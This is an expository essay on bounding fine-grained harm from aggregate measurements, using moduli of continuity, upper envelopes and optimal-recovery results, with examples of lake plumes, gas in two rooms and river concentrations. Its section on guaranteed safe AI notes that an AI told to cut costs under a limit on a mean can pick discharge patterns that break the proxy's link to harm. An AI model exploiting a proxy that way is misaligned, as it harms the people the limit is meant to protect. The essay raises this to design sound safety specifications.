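# Bounding Fine-Grained Harm Through Aggregate Variables: Lipschitz Constants and Moduli of Continuity

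## What it means to bound harm by bounding aggregates

Bounding harm through aggregate variables means proving that a limit on a few coarse numbers, such as totals or averages, also limits a harm that depends on details those numbers leave out. Regulators and engineers often use coarse limits because they can measure and control a mean concentration or a global temperature but cannot write down the full state of a lake or an atmosphere. Whether such a limit protects anyone depends on how much harm is possible at a given value of the coarse number, which the rule seldom includes.

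Suppose a rule requires the mean concentration of a pollutant in a lake to stay at or below 10 micrograms per litre, and a hypothetical lake is exactly at that limit. If the water is well mixed, a swimmer is exposed to 10 micrograms per litre everywhere. But if half the pollutant is in a plume around the outfall (the mouth of the discharge pipe), and the plume fills one per cent of the lake, the concentration is 500 micrograms per litre in the plume and about 5 elsewhere. The mean is still 10, so the lake complies with the rule even though a swimmer at the outfall is exposed to fifty times the permitted mean concentration.

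American water regulation deliberately allows this pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Quality Standards Handbook* (2014), its guidance to states and tribes, describes "mixing zones", small areas near outfalls where a pollutant may exceed its criterion as long as the waterbody as a whole keeps its designated use. The agency advises states to prohibit mixing zones that endanger recreational areas. In *Initial Zones of Dilution for Bacteria in Rivers and Streams*, King (2008) went further and advised against permitting any mixing zone with elevated bacteria levels in rivers and streams designated for swimming, partly because incomplete mixing can persist for many channel widths downstream and a plume can drift to the shore where people bathe.

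Harm can be distributed very unevenly. Schenker, Zhou and Pfister (2026), in *Spatially Explicit Assessment of Pathogen-Related Health Impacts in Life Cycle Assessment*, modelled wastewater bacteria across Swiss rivers and lakes and found *E. coli* concentrations spanning nine orders of magnitude. Ten of the 503 official bathing sites carried 64 per cent of the estimated health burden. Among sites with any burden, the mean was 3.4 years of healthy life lost per year and the median was 0.0024. The total is very uncertain, mostly because the dose–response and incidence figures are uncertain, but an error that scaled every site's burden by the same factor would not change the shares.

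### The terms, defined on the lake

A microstate is a complete description of the system at the finest level that matters for the harm. For the lake, it includes the concentration at every point and the position of every swimmer. An aggregate is a coarse variable computed from the microstate. In this example it is the mean concentration, and q(x) denotes its value in microstate x. Microstates with the same aggregate values form a cell. The evenly mixed lake and the lake with the plume are both in the cell where q = 10.

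A harm function H assigns each microstate a number that measures its harm. Suppose H is the largest dose any swimmer swallows in one swim, and each swimmer swallows 30 millilitres of water. If someone swims at the outfall, H is 0.3 micrograms in the mixed lake and 15 micrograms in the lake with the plume.

EPA reasons that mixing zones covering a small share of a waterbody will probably have little effect on its use as a whole, provided they avoid unique or critical habitats. That is sensible if harm adds up by area, but it would be wrong if harm depends only on the exposure of the worst-exposed person, because the size of the plume makes no difference once somebody is in it.

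The modulus of continuity says how much the harm can change when the aggregates change by a given amount. For an ordinary function f, the modulus at δ is the supremum (the least upper bound) of |f(x) − f(y)| over all pairs of points no more than δ apart. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Continuity, modulus of*, Henri Lebesgue introduced the definition in 1910 for functions of one real variable, although mathematicians knew the idea in essence before. To bound harm, one measures the distance between two microstates by their aggregates alone:

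ω(δ) = the supremum of |H(x) − H(y)| over all admissible x and y with |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ δ.

A pair is admissible if both its microstates belong to the admissible class, the set of microstates that physics, design or assumption allows. A true modulus must also shrink to zero as δ does, which is impossible if harm varies within a cell.

Sometimes the modulus is a straight line. If the ratio of change in output to change in input is bounded, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest such ratio, so |H(x) − H(y)| ≤ L · |q(x) − q(y)| for every admissible pair. If the lake is always well mixed, a swimmer at the outfall receives a dose of 0.03 litres times the mean concentration, so L = 0.03. If currents instead hold the plume in a fixed pattern, with the concentration at the outfall always fifty times the mean, the dose is still proportional to the mean, but L = 1.5. The lake, the pollutant and the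 harm function are the same in both cases, so the fifty-fold difference in L comes entirely from the admissible class.

The constant L also has units, here micrograms swallowed per microgram per litre. With several aggregates, such as a concentration and a temperature, distance is undefined until someone decides how many degrees count as much as one microgram per litre, and L depends on that decision.

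### Linear, Hölder and logarithmic

Many harm functions have a modulus of continuity but no Lipschitz constant. A Hölder modulus has the form Cδ^α, with α between zero and one. A logarithmic modulus, such as C divided by the logarithm of 1/δ, falls even more slowly as δ shrinks. The table compares Lipschitz, Hölder and logarithmic bounds, with α set at one half and the constants chosen so that each allows 10 units of harm when the aggregate deviates by 0.1 from its reference value.

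| Deviation of the aggregate | Linear: 100δ | Hölder: 31.6√δ | Logarithmic: 10 / log₁₀(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

Under the linear modulus, a tenfold cut in the deviation cuts the harm bound tenfold. Under the Hölder modulus, the same cut divides the bound by 10^α, which is about 3.2 here and would be only 2 if α were 0.3. Under the logarithmic modulus, successive tenfold cuts reduce the bound by smaller and smaller fractions, first by a half, then by a third, then by a quarter. To bring the bound from 10 to 1, an operator must tighten control of the aggregate by a factor of ten in the linear case, a hundred in the Hölder case and a billion in the logarithmic case.

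Mathematicians who study unstable problems consider the Hölder case favorable. *Continuous Dependence for Backward Parabolic Operators with Log-Lipschitz Coefficients* (2008) takes up Fritz John's notion of a "well-behaved" problem, in which "only a fixed percentage of the significant digits need be lost", and identifies it with Hölder dependence under a prescribed bound on the solutions. If α is one half, six reliable digits in the aggregates give three in the harm, whereas a logarithmic modulus gives less than one.

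Even within a single physical problem, the form of the bound can depend on where the error is measured. *A stabilized nonconforming finite element method for the elliptic Cauchy problem* (2014) concerns the recovery of a steady field, such as the temperature inside a solid body, from measurements on part of the surface. Given a cap on the overall size of the field, the error in any region a fixed distance inside the boundary obeys a Hölder bound, with an exponent that depends on that distance. Over the whole body, the known bound is only logarithmic. The inputs are surface measurements rather than averages, but a safety engineer faces the same choice, because a guarantee over the whole domain may require far more precision than one that excludes a thin layer near the boundary. The cap on the field serves as an admissible class, since the constants in both bounds depend on it.

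A wrong guess about the modulus's shape is especially dangerous when it understates harm at small deviations. If an analyst measures 10 units of harm at a deviation of 0.1 and draws a straight line to zero, the analyst will promise at most 1 unit at 0.01. If the true modulus follows a square root, the harm there can be about three times that bound, and the ratio grows as the limit on the deviation tightens.

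### The inference and what it needs

If no admissible microstate whose aggregates equal a reference value q₀ contains more harm than h₀, and the aggregates stay within δ of q₀, then the harm never exceeds h₀ + ω(δ), or h₀ + Lδ where a Lipschitz constant L exists. For the lake with the fixed plume, the reference is clean water, so q₀ and h₀ are both zero, and a mean of at most 10 micrograms per litre guarantees a dose of at most 15 micrograms. The same calculation can convert a limit on harm into a limit on the mean. If toxicologists allow 1 microgram per swim, the mean has to stay below about 0.67 micrograms per litre, one fifteenth of the rule's limit.

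Bounding harm through aggregates requires four things. The first is a harm function, which specifies whose harm counts and how. The second is a justified choice of admissible class. For water, this is largely a claim about mixing, and modellers make different claims for different places. Schenker and colleagues assumed that effluent mixes instantly and completely in the river or lake segment that receives it, but calculated separate, higher concentrations for the plumes near river inflows into lakes. The third is the constant (or the whole modulus), which has to hold for the worst pair of microstates in the class, not just for typical ones. The fourth is a proof that the aggregates stay within their limits, which for a lake means accounting for what flows in, flows out and decays.

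If the class or the constant is wrong, nothing in the monitoring data need show it. The mean stays under its limit either way.

### Why guaranteed safe AI raises the question

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, since testers may miss serious failures. They proposed that such systems carry quantitative guarantees like those society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants. Their framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions change the world. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification within the world model.

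In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A set, rather than a single distribution, can represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

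Much therefore depends on what a "state" contains. Dalrymple and colleagues require states to be detailed enough to express the safety specifications of interest. They also note that a more abstract state space can make specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but may make predictions less accurate. The case for abstraction is strong in large systems. One of their examples is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes which verifiably stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem. A verifier for such schemes would more plausibly work with regional temperature and rainfall than with every reef and wheat field.

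The framework has a standard for when a coarse model is faithful to a fine one. On its six-level scale of world models, the second-highest level consists of models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. The definition starts from a detailed state space X with dynamics f. A sound abstraction adds a coarser state space A, a relation a that links each detailed state to the coarse states describing it, and coarse dynamics g, such that

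f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where the composition runs from left to right. In words: let the detailed system take a step and then describe the result coarsely, and the outcome must lie within what one gets by describing first and letting the coarse model take the step. The coarse model may allow for things that never happen, but it may not miss anything that does. For the lake, X holds the full concentration fields, A holds ranges of the mean, and g is a mass balance with margins for error. If the abstraction is sound, tomorrow's true mean always falls within the range that g predicts.

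The harm function does not appear in that condition. Soundness relates the coarse dynamics to the fine dynamics, but the swimmer's dose is a function on X, which the coarse model has discarded. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the mean will stay below 10 for a century without establishing anything about the dose at the outfall. The granularity requirement exposes this problem if the specification is "no swimmer swallows more than 1 microgram", because nobody can state that in terms of means. The requirement misses the problem if the specification's author has already written "the mean stays below 10" and regards that as safety.

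A proven constant turns the specification about swimmers into one about means, with the limit at 0.67. The coarse model can handle this new specification, which is an example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a conservative safety predicate, a condition sufficient for safety but not necessary.

A correlation cannot replace the constant. The same paper warns that a proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. Suppose the mean and the outfall concentration rose and fell together for thirty years because the plant's operators always discharged in the same way. An AI system told to cut costs subject to a limit on the mean has no reason to follow that pattern. It can choose any discharge pattern that the limit permits, including patterns absent from the record, so the constant has to cover the whole admissible class.

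The harm function is no easier to specify. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition, which they offer only as a starting point. Outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1, the model includes a default utility, and an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome below the default when some alternative would have led to a better one. The shortfall below the default would serve as a harm function. It can never exceed 1, so a computed bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. They also concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Linking aggregates to harm often requires information from outside the dynamics.

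Learned world models have a similar gap. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026, observes that a state adequate for predicting reward may omit the contact, occupancy or intent information that a safety constraint needs. It names two methods that point towards safety-aware representations, but finds that neither certifies in general that the state is sufficient for safety.

Proofs may soon take less work than checking the assumptions behind them. In mid-2025, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged in *Singapore Consensus* that formal and quantitative methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since moved £18 million set aside for machine-learning work into tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts. The programme starts with cybersecurity and lists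 climate and epidemiological modelling among its later targets. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as verification scales up, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. An unproved constant that converts a mean into a dose is one of those assumptions.

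## Testing whether the aggregates can bound the harm at all

A short proof decides whether a constant L can exist, so it is worth doing before anyone tries to find one. Suppose harm obeys a modulus of continuity in the aggregates,

|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ ω(|q(x) − q(y)|) for every admissible x and y,

and suppose ω(0) = 0, as any modulus that shrinks to zero requires. Take two admissible microstates in the same cell. Their aggregates are equal, so the right-hand side is ω(0), which is zero, and H(x) must equal H(y). Harm is therefore identical throughout every cell. If g(a) denotes the harm that all admissible microstates with aggregates a have in common, then H(x) = g(q(x)), and harm was a function of the aggregates all along.

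The lake had a Lipschitz constant because each class, whether well mixed or with a fixed plume, allowed only one pattern of concentration for a given mean. If one class contains both patterns, it has no Lipschitz constant. A well-mixed lake and a lake with the plume, both with a mean of 10, are then in the same cell with doses 14.7 micrograms apart, and no L can satisfy 14.7 ≤ L × 0.

In practice, the test is a search for two admissible microstates with the same aggregates but different harm. One such pair rules out a modulus that vanishes at zero. Failing to find a pair doesn't prove that none exists, so a positive answer needs an argument that covers every cell. Such an argument is sometimes possible when harms add up. For example, if each kilogram of a pollutant does the same damage wherever it lands, total damage depends only on total emissions. But people usually choose aggregates because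 they cannot track the details, and whenever harm depends on those details, the aggregates will fail the test.

### The modulus over an admissible class

Even when harm varies within cells, one can ask how much it can change as the aggregates change. The answer depends heavily on the admissible class F, so from here on ω(ε; F) denotes the modulus over that class. At ε = 0, only pairs of microstates in the same cell count, so ω(0; F) is the residual, the largest difference in harm within any one cell. Those pairs also count at every larger ε, so ω(ε; F) is never less than ω(0; F). Better instruments reduce ε but not the residual, which can be reduced only by adding aggregates or justifying a smaller class.

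The modulus over a class has a history in both optimal recovery and statistics. Optimal recovery is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a quantity can be computed from incomplete data about an object that belongs to a known class. Donoho (1994), in *Asymptotic minimax risk for sup-norm loss*, traces this setting to work by Micchelli and Rivlin in the 1970s. In statistics, according to Cai and Low (2004), in *Minimax estimation of linear functionals over nonconvex parameter spaces*, Donoho and Liu introduced the modulus over a class in 1991 to study the estimation of a single quantity from noisy data. Donoho (1994), in *Statistical Estimation and Optimal Recovery*, then showed a correspondence between the best procedures in the two fields and showed that the modulus measures how difficult the estimation is. In the safety setting, the unknown object is the microstate, the data are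 the aggregates, and the quantity is the harm.

The residual limits every method of estimating harm from aggregates. Suppose two admissible microstates have the same aggregates, but their harms are 20 and 24. A method that uses only the aggregates must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong by at least 2 for one of them. The same argument applies to every pair in every cell, so no estimate from the aggregates alone can have a worst-case error below ω(0; F)/2, whether it comes from a regression, a neural network or an expert.

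That floor can also be reached when a single number measures the harm. *Computing a Quantity of Interest from Observational Data* (DeVore, Foucart and colleagues, 2018) states that, for any class and any target quantity, the best possible error within a cell is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the target's values there, and the best estimate is the ball's centre. For a number, the ball is an interval, so an analyst who knows the least and greatest harm in a cell should report the midpoint, which will be wrong by at most half the spread.

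Many analysts instead tune a simulation until it reproduces the measured aggregates, then report the harm in the simulation. Foucart (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonlinear Estimation with Convex Models*, calls such methods data- and model-consistent maps and notes that their worst-case error is at most twice the lowest achievable. That is reassuring for estimation but less so for safety, because the simulation can underestimate the harm by the full residual. For example, a simulation that always spreads the pollutant evenly reproduces the mean exactly but gives the lowest dose at the outfall that the class allows.

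### The upper envelope

A safety limit does not need an estimate of harm. It needs a ceiling. The upper envelope is

U(a) = the supremum of H(x) over all x in F with q(x) = a,

and a limit on the aggregates keeps harm at or below h exactly when U(a) ≤ h for every value a that the limit permits. How low the harm might be in the same cell is irrelevant to the guarantee, although it affects how often the limit will be stricter than the actual state required.

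Harm can fail the first test completely while the limit on the mean remains sound. Suppose currents on the lake vary, so that the concentration at the outfall, where someone always swims, can be anything from one to fifty times the mean. The dose then varies within a cell, and harm has no Lipschitz constant. The envelope is still U(a) = 1.5a, so the limit on the mean is 0.67 micrograms per litre, the same as for the plume that never moves.

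The envelope can therefore have a Lipschitz constant even when harm itself has none, and anyone auditing a safety case should check which of the two the quoted constant describes. The envelope's constant L is enough for the bound h₀ + Lδ, with h₀ = U(q₀), because that bound concerns only the greatest harm in each cell. Using ω(δ; F) in place of Lδ is also valid but counts the residual twice, because h₀ is already the harm of the worst microstate in the reference cell and ω adds the whole spread within a cell again.

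### Two rooms and one average

Two equal rooms share a gas supply, and an operator measures only the average level a. Harm is the higher of the two levels, since somebody may be in either room. The ventilation design guarantees that the levels never differ by more than d. A limit on how steeply the level can change from place to place can provide such a guarantee. In this example, d = 8 in the meter's units.

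Let s be the difference between the levels, so that 0 ≤ s ≤ d. The rooms are at a + s/2 and a − s/2, and harm is

H = a + s/2.

At a fixed average a, harm is lowest when the rooms have equal gas levels and highest when s = d, so the upper envelope is U(a) = a + d/2. At an average of 20, harm lies between 20 and 24. For averages below d/2, the upper envelope is 2a instead, because gas levels cannot be negative and so s cannot exceed 2a.

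For the modulus, compare two states x and y whose averages differ by at most ε. The difference in harm is the difference in averages plus half the difference in s. The first part is at most ε and the second at most d/2. Both reach their maximum together when x has the higher average and the full difference between rooms while y has equal rooms, so

ω(ε; F) = ε + d/2.

The residual is d/2 = 4. No estimate from the average can guarantee an error below half the residual, d/4 = 2, and the estimate a + d/4 achieves this bound. If the average is 20, the true value is between 20 and 24, so the estimate of 22 is off by at most 2.

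To keep harm at or below h, the operator needs a + d/2 ≤ h, so the highest permitted average is h − d/2 (or h/2 when h is less than d). For h = 30, this limit is 26. If the meter can be wrong by 1 in either direction, the highest permitted reading is 25.

With these numbers, the double counting raises the bound on harm by 4. If the average starts at 20, where harm is at most 24, and drifts by up to 1, the envelope gives a bound of 25, while the modulus gives 24 + ω(1; F) = 24 + 5 = 29. Both bounds are true, but an operator who used the second would shut the plant down at averages that were safe.

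A directional modulus avoids some of this waste. In *On Adaptive Estimation of Linear Functionals*, Cai and Low (2005) use an "ordered" modulus, the greatest increase in the target between a microstate in one class and a microstate in another when their data differ by at most ε. Suppose the rooms were well mixed at the last inspection. Going from mixed states to states where the rooms differ by up to 8, harm can rise by ε + 4. In the opposite direction it can rise by only ε, because mixing the rooms again at the same average never makes the worse room worse. The two-sided modulus is the larger of these numbers, ε + 4, whichever direction the change takes.

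### When the readings are noisy

So far the aggregates were exact, apart from a margin on the meter. If a reading can be wrong by up to ε, two microstates whose aggregates differ by at most 2ε can produce the same reading, because one reading can be high and the other low. The half-the-spread argument then gives a floor of ω(2ε; F)/2 on the worst-case error. Hohage and Miller (2018), in *Optimal convergence rates for sparsity promoting wavelet-regularization in Besov spaces*, use this bound to show that no reconstruction method, linear or nonlinear, can beat certain error rates. For the two rooms, the floor is ε + d/4, and using the reading plus d/4 as the estimate attains it.

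An exact theorem describes the best estimate when the data and the target are both linear. Foucart and Paouris (2023), in *Near-Optimal Estimation of Linear Functionals with Log-Concave Observation Errors*, state it as follows. Let the aggregates q and the harm T be linear functions of the microstate. Let the admissible class F and the set E of possible reading errors each be convex (containing every blend of any two members), closed, and symmetric about zero. Then the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve is

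the supremum of |T(z)| over all z in F with q(z) in E,

and a linear formula achieves it. The microstates z are those that noise could make indistinguishable from zero, so the theorem equates the unavoidable error with the most harm that can hide behind a reading of zero. If E contains all errors up to ε, this is again ω(2ε; F)/2. The reason is that for any x and y in F, symmetry and convexity put (x − y)/2 in F as well, so one microstate can do the work of a pair.

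The theorem also shows how to estimate harm with a weighted sum of the measured aggregates. The estimate's error is at most the largest gap over F between the true harm and the weighted sum of exact aggregates, plus the largest effect that the errors in E can have on that sum. The best weights minimise this total, and the minimum equals the supremum above. Large weights may make the sum track harm more closely, but they also magnify the errors.

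The theorem does not apply directly to the higher of two levels, because that quantity is not linear. It does apply to the level in the first room, measured as a deviation from some background so that negative values make sense. The weight on the average must be 1, because with any other weight the error grows without limit as the levels in both rooms rise together. The best error is then ε + d/2. The level in the worse room is easier to estimate, with a best error of ε + d/4, because that room is never below the average, while a named room can be above or below it.

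Foucart's 2025 theorem covers maxima, which the linear theorem does not. If F is convex and contains zero, and harm is the largest of several linear quantities, then some optimal estimate is the largest of several formulas, each a constant plus a weighted sum of the aggregates. F need not be symmetric, so the theorem allows for gas levels that cannot be negative. Foucart extends the result to any ranked value, such as the fifth-largest, which would suit a rule about the fifth-worst of a hundred rooms. Noisy readings need no separate proof, because one can treat the microstate and the error as a single unknown.

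Donoho's sup-norm paper describes the noise in optimal recovery as the choice of a "malicious opponent". Random noise is gentler, but not by much. For a linear target over a convex class, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Cai and Low report that the best estimate of the form "constant plus weighted data" has a worst-case mean squared error between ω(2σ; F)²/8 and ω(2σ; F)²/4. In terms of root-mean-square error, that is between 0.35 and 0.5 times ω(2σ; F), and the upper end matches the floor against an opponent who can shift the data by σ. Nonlinear methods improve the mean squared error by a factor of at most 1.25. (In their setting the data cover the whole unknown function, so the distance inside ω is between functions rather than between aggregates.)

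The convexity assumption is a real restriction on the noise. Foucart and Paouris give a counterexample that amounts to a gauge whose reading is always too high or too low by the same amount. If the quantity lies within 5 of zero and the error is always 10, a positive reading must be 10 too high and a negative one 10 too low, so the quantity can be recovered exactly, though not by any linear formula.

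Convexity also restricts the class. A plant with two operating modes may have a class that is not convex, because a half-and-half blend of the modes can be a state the plant never enters. Cai and Low found that for a finite union of convex classes, the modulus still determines how fast the smallest achievable error shrinks as the noise falls, but the performance of linear estimates depends on the modulus over the convex hull, which is the class with all the blends added. In some of their examples, the best linear estimate never converges to the truth, while a nonlinear one that first works out which class applies converges quickly. An analyst who uses one linear estimate across both modes may therefore find a large error that a nonlinear estimate from the same aggregates could avoid.

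Cai and Low prove that for a linear target over a convex class, the modulus is a concave function of ε. Their proof blends the worst pair at one deviation with the worst pair at another, which gives a pair at an intermediate deviation. The same proof works with distances between linear aggregates. Concavity implies that ω(Dε; F) ≤ D · ω(ε; F) for any D above 1, so cutting the deviation tenfold can cut the modulus at most tenfold. Extrapolating from one measured deviation along a straight line down to zero can therefore err only by understating the modulus.

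Even when the residual is zero, the error bound need not be linear. In one of Donoho's examples, somebody records an entire curve with an error whose integrated square is at most ε², and wants to estimate the curve's height at one point. If the slope never exceeds C, the best achievable worst-case error is about 1.14 · C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3). This is a Hölder bound with exponent two thirds, so reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces the worst-case error by a factor of four.

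With a limited number of sensors, the residual returns. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, studied the recovery of a smooth function from m noisy point measurements. They found that the best achievable error is, up to constant factors, the sum of a term that shrinks with the noise and a term that depends on m and the function's smoothness and remains even when the noise is zero. In a simple one-dimensional case, with one degree of smoothness and the same averaging norm for the function class and the error, these terms are (σ²/m)^(1/3) and 1/m, where σ is the noise level. With 100 sensors, they are about equal when σ is roughly 0.01, measured relative to the size of the class. Below that level, spending money on quieter sensors would barely reduce the error, while spending it on more sensors would reduce both terms.

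### Removing the limit on the difference

Suppose the ventilation fails and nothing limits d. At an average of 20, all the gas may be in one room, so harm can be anywhere between 20 and 40. At an average of 200, it can be anywhere between 200 and 400. The spread grows without bound as the average rises, so over the whole class the residual is infinite, and ω(ε; F) is infinite for every ε.

The envelope still exists because gas levels cannot be negative. It is now U(a) = 2a, so the permitted average for a harm limit of 30 drops from 26 to 15. The operator no longer has a useful estimate of harm and can guarantee safety only by running the plant at little more than half its former level.

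That bound depends on the number of rooms and on the quantity never being negative. With n equal rooms, the envelope is n times the average, so a building with a hundred rooms needs an average of at most 0.3 to guarantee that no room exceeds 30. In a lake, the pollutant can collect in an arbitrarily small volume, so the average puts no ceiling on the concentration at any point. If the quantity can be negative, as a temperature anomaly or a trading profit can, one of two rooms may be at +1,000 and the other at −1,000 with an average of zero, so no limit on the average constrains the worse room.

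| | Difference at most 8 | No limit, levels never negative | No limit, levels of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm at an average of 20 | 24 | 40 | unlimited |
| Best worst-case error at an average of 20 | 2 | 10 | unlimited |
| Residual over the whole class | 4 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Highest average that keeps harm at or below 30 | 26 | 15 | none |

Foucart and Paouris prove a general version of the last column. Suppose the microstate can change in some direction without changing the aggregates, and the class permits changes of any size in that direction. Then every estimate of a linear target that varies along that direction has infinite worst-case error. In the two-room example, moving in this direction raises one room's value and lowers the other's by the same amount.

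Without an admissible class to restrict the possible functions, the data are useless in the worst case. DeVore, Foucart and colleagues show this by taking any nonzero function h for which all the measurements are zero. A reconstruction method cannot distinguish h from −h, so its error on at least one of them is no smaller than if it had ignored the data and answered zero. The admissible class is therefore as much a part of the evidence for a bound as the measurements are, and the person who signs the safety case has to be able to defend the choice of class.

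### Jumps in the harm

Harm can also fail to have a useful modulus when the residual is zero. Suppose the ventilation is restored and works perfectly, so that d = 0 and both rooms are always at the average. Suppose also that the gas ignites if the level reaches 50, injuring 100 people, and that nobody is hurt otherwise. Harm is now a function of the average and is constant on every cell. But it jumps from 0 to 100 injuries when the average reaches 50, so ω(ε; F) = 100 for every positive ε. This example shows that being constant on cells is necessary but not sufficient for a modulus that shrinks to zero. The function g that turns aggregates into harm must also be uniformly continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the aggregates produces a small change in harm wherever on the scale it occurs.

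A small difference in gas level between the rooms also makes the residual jump. With d = 8, a cell with an average of 47 contains states where the worse room is at 47 and nobody is hurt, and states where it is at 51 and 100 people are hurt. The difference between rooms raises the highest gas level by at most 4, but it raises the residual from 0 to 100.

The envelope is more useful here, since it is zero for every average below 46 and 100 from 46 upwards. An operator whose meter is accurate to within 1 can therefore prevent ignition by keeping the reading below 45. The modulus doesn't show this because it is a supremum over the whole class, so a jump in harm at 50 sets its value even for a plant that runs at 10. If the operator can prove that the average stays below 46 and restricts the class accordingly, the modulus falls to zero. That proof has to rest on the plant's dynamics or controls,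 not on low past readings.

If harm rises steeply instead of jumping, it has a Lipschitz constant, but the constant is too large to be useful. If the probability of ignition rises linearly from 0 to 1 over half a unit of gas, and harm is the expected number of injuries, then L is 200 injuries per unit in the well-mixed rooms. Starting from a state with no expected injuries, a drift of one unit gives a bound of 200 injuries, even though at most 100 people in the building can be hurt.

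## Getting from an average to the worst place or the worst-off person

A limit on a lake's mean concentration also limits the peak if the concentration cannot change too steeply from place to place. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance. L is the Lipschitz constant of concentration as a function of position, so it describes the admissible class of concentration profiles. A separate constant links the aggregate to the harm, and we can use L to calculate it.

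### A cone under the peak

Suppose the concentration is never negative. Let M be its total over the region and P its highest value. The concentration is at least P − L one unit from the peak, at least P − 2L two units away, and so on until this floor reaches zero at distance P/L. The concentration therefore lies on or above a cone of height P and radius P/L centred on the peak. M is at least the amount under the cone, and solving this inequality for P gives the bound.

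In one dimension the cone is a triangle with base 2P/L and area P²/L, so P²/L ≤ M and P ≤ √(LM). In two dimensions it is an ordinary cone with volume πP³/(3L²). In three dimensions, adding up spherical shells of area 4πr² and concentration P − Lr from r = 0 to r = P/L gives πP⁴/(3L³).

| Dimensions | Bound on the peak | Fall in the bound when M halves | Fall in the bound when L halves |
|---|---|---|---|
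| One (a river) | √(LM) | 29% | 29% |
| Two (a shallow lake) | (3L²M/π)^(1/3) | 21% | 37% |
| Three (a deep lake, the air) | (3L³M/π)^(1/4) | 16% | 41% |

If the peak is far enough from any boundary for the whole cone to fit, these formulas give the tightest upper bound possible from M and L alone, because the cone is itself an admissible concentration field.

All three bounds are Hölder in the total, with exponents of one half, one third and one quarter. In a deep lake, where the exponent is one quarter, an agency must cut the total by a factor of sixteen to halve the guaranteed peak by that means alone. The real peak may fall much faster. If every source halves its discharge and the pattern stays the same, the concentration and its steepness halve everywhere. The bound then halves too, because it is proportional to M^(1/4)L^(3/4), where M is the total and L is the limit on steepness. If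 the agency can vouch for the halved total but not for a gentler slope, the bound falls by only 16 per cent.

### A gentle river and a steep one

A hypothetical river is 100 kilometres long, with a uniform cross-section and a mean concentration of 2 micrograms per litre. M is the mean times the length, or 200. If mixing along the river keeps the concentration from changing by more than 0.5 micrograms per litre in a kilometre, the peak is at most √(0.5 × 200) = 10 micrograms per litre. If the concentration can change by 50 micrograms per litre in a kilometre, the peak can reach √(50 × 200) = 100. To guarantee at most 10 micrograms per litre everywhere, the authority could allow a mean of 2 in the first case but only 0.02 in the second.

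The triangle under the peak extends 20 kilometres each way in the gentle river and 2 kilometres in the steep one. If the peak is at the end of the reach, only half the triangle fits, and the bound rises to √(2LM), which is 14 for the gentle river and 141 for the steep one. The same bound applies at an outfall. The water just upstream of the pipe may be almost clean, so no finite L describes the jump, but the argument needs only a limit on the slope downstream.

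If the concentration can change only very slowly along the river, the triangle is longer than the river and the formula fails. With L = 0.02 it gives √(0.02 × 200) = 2, which is only the mean. But a concentration that falls steadily from 2.5 at the midpoint to 1.5 at both ends also has a mean of 2 and stays within the limit. An inequality that Ostrowski proved in 1938 gives a valid bound for this case. Babenko, Babenko and Kovalenko (2020), in *Korneichuk-Stechkin lemma, Ostrowski and Landau inequalities, and optimal recovery problems*, describe it as using a limit on a function's derivative to bound how far any value can be from the mean. For a river of length ℓ, that distance is at most Lℓ/4 at the midpoint and Lℓ/2 at an end, or 0.5 and 1 in this case. Like the bound for the two rooms, the resulting bound is the mean plus a fixed allowance for unevenness.

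Ostrowski's inequality also quantifies how much extra monitoring tightens the bound. Babenko and colleagues study how accurately a function can be recovered from its means over n intervals, which they note are what analog measuring devices report. If the river authority measures the mean in each of n equal sections, the peak is at most Lℓ/(2n) above the highest section mean. In the steep river, a hundred one-kilometre sections would reduce this margin to 25 micrograms per litre.

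Suppose instead that the concentration below an outfall falls by at most 5 per cent per kilometre, as it might if the pollutant decays without being diluted. If the river is long enough, the area under the curve downstream of the peak is then at least P/0.05, so P ≤ 0.05 × M. For M = 200 the bound is again 10, but it is now linear in M, so halving the total halves the bound. A large tributary would invalidate it, because dilution can reduce the concentration faster than decay does.

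### The general family

The cone bound is what mathematicians call an interpolation inequality, which limits one measure of a function by a product of powers of two others. Another example is Landau's inequality. For a function on an infinite line, the square of the greatest slope is at most twice the greatest size times the greatest second derivative.

The river bound is a special case of Landau's inequality. Let F(x) be the amount of pollutant upstream of point x, minus half the total, so that F runs from −M/2 to M/2. The slope of F is the concentration, and its second derivative is the slope of the concentration. The inequality then becomes P² ≤ 2 × (M/2) × L = LM.

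According to *Functions of bounded variation, the derivative of the one dimensional maximal function*, Kolmogorov generalised Landau's inequality to higher derivatives, and one can now regard it as a special case of the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequalities "save for the issue of best constants". These inequalities cover any number of dimensions and many kinds of average, including the total energy of a flow.

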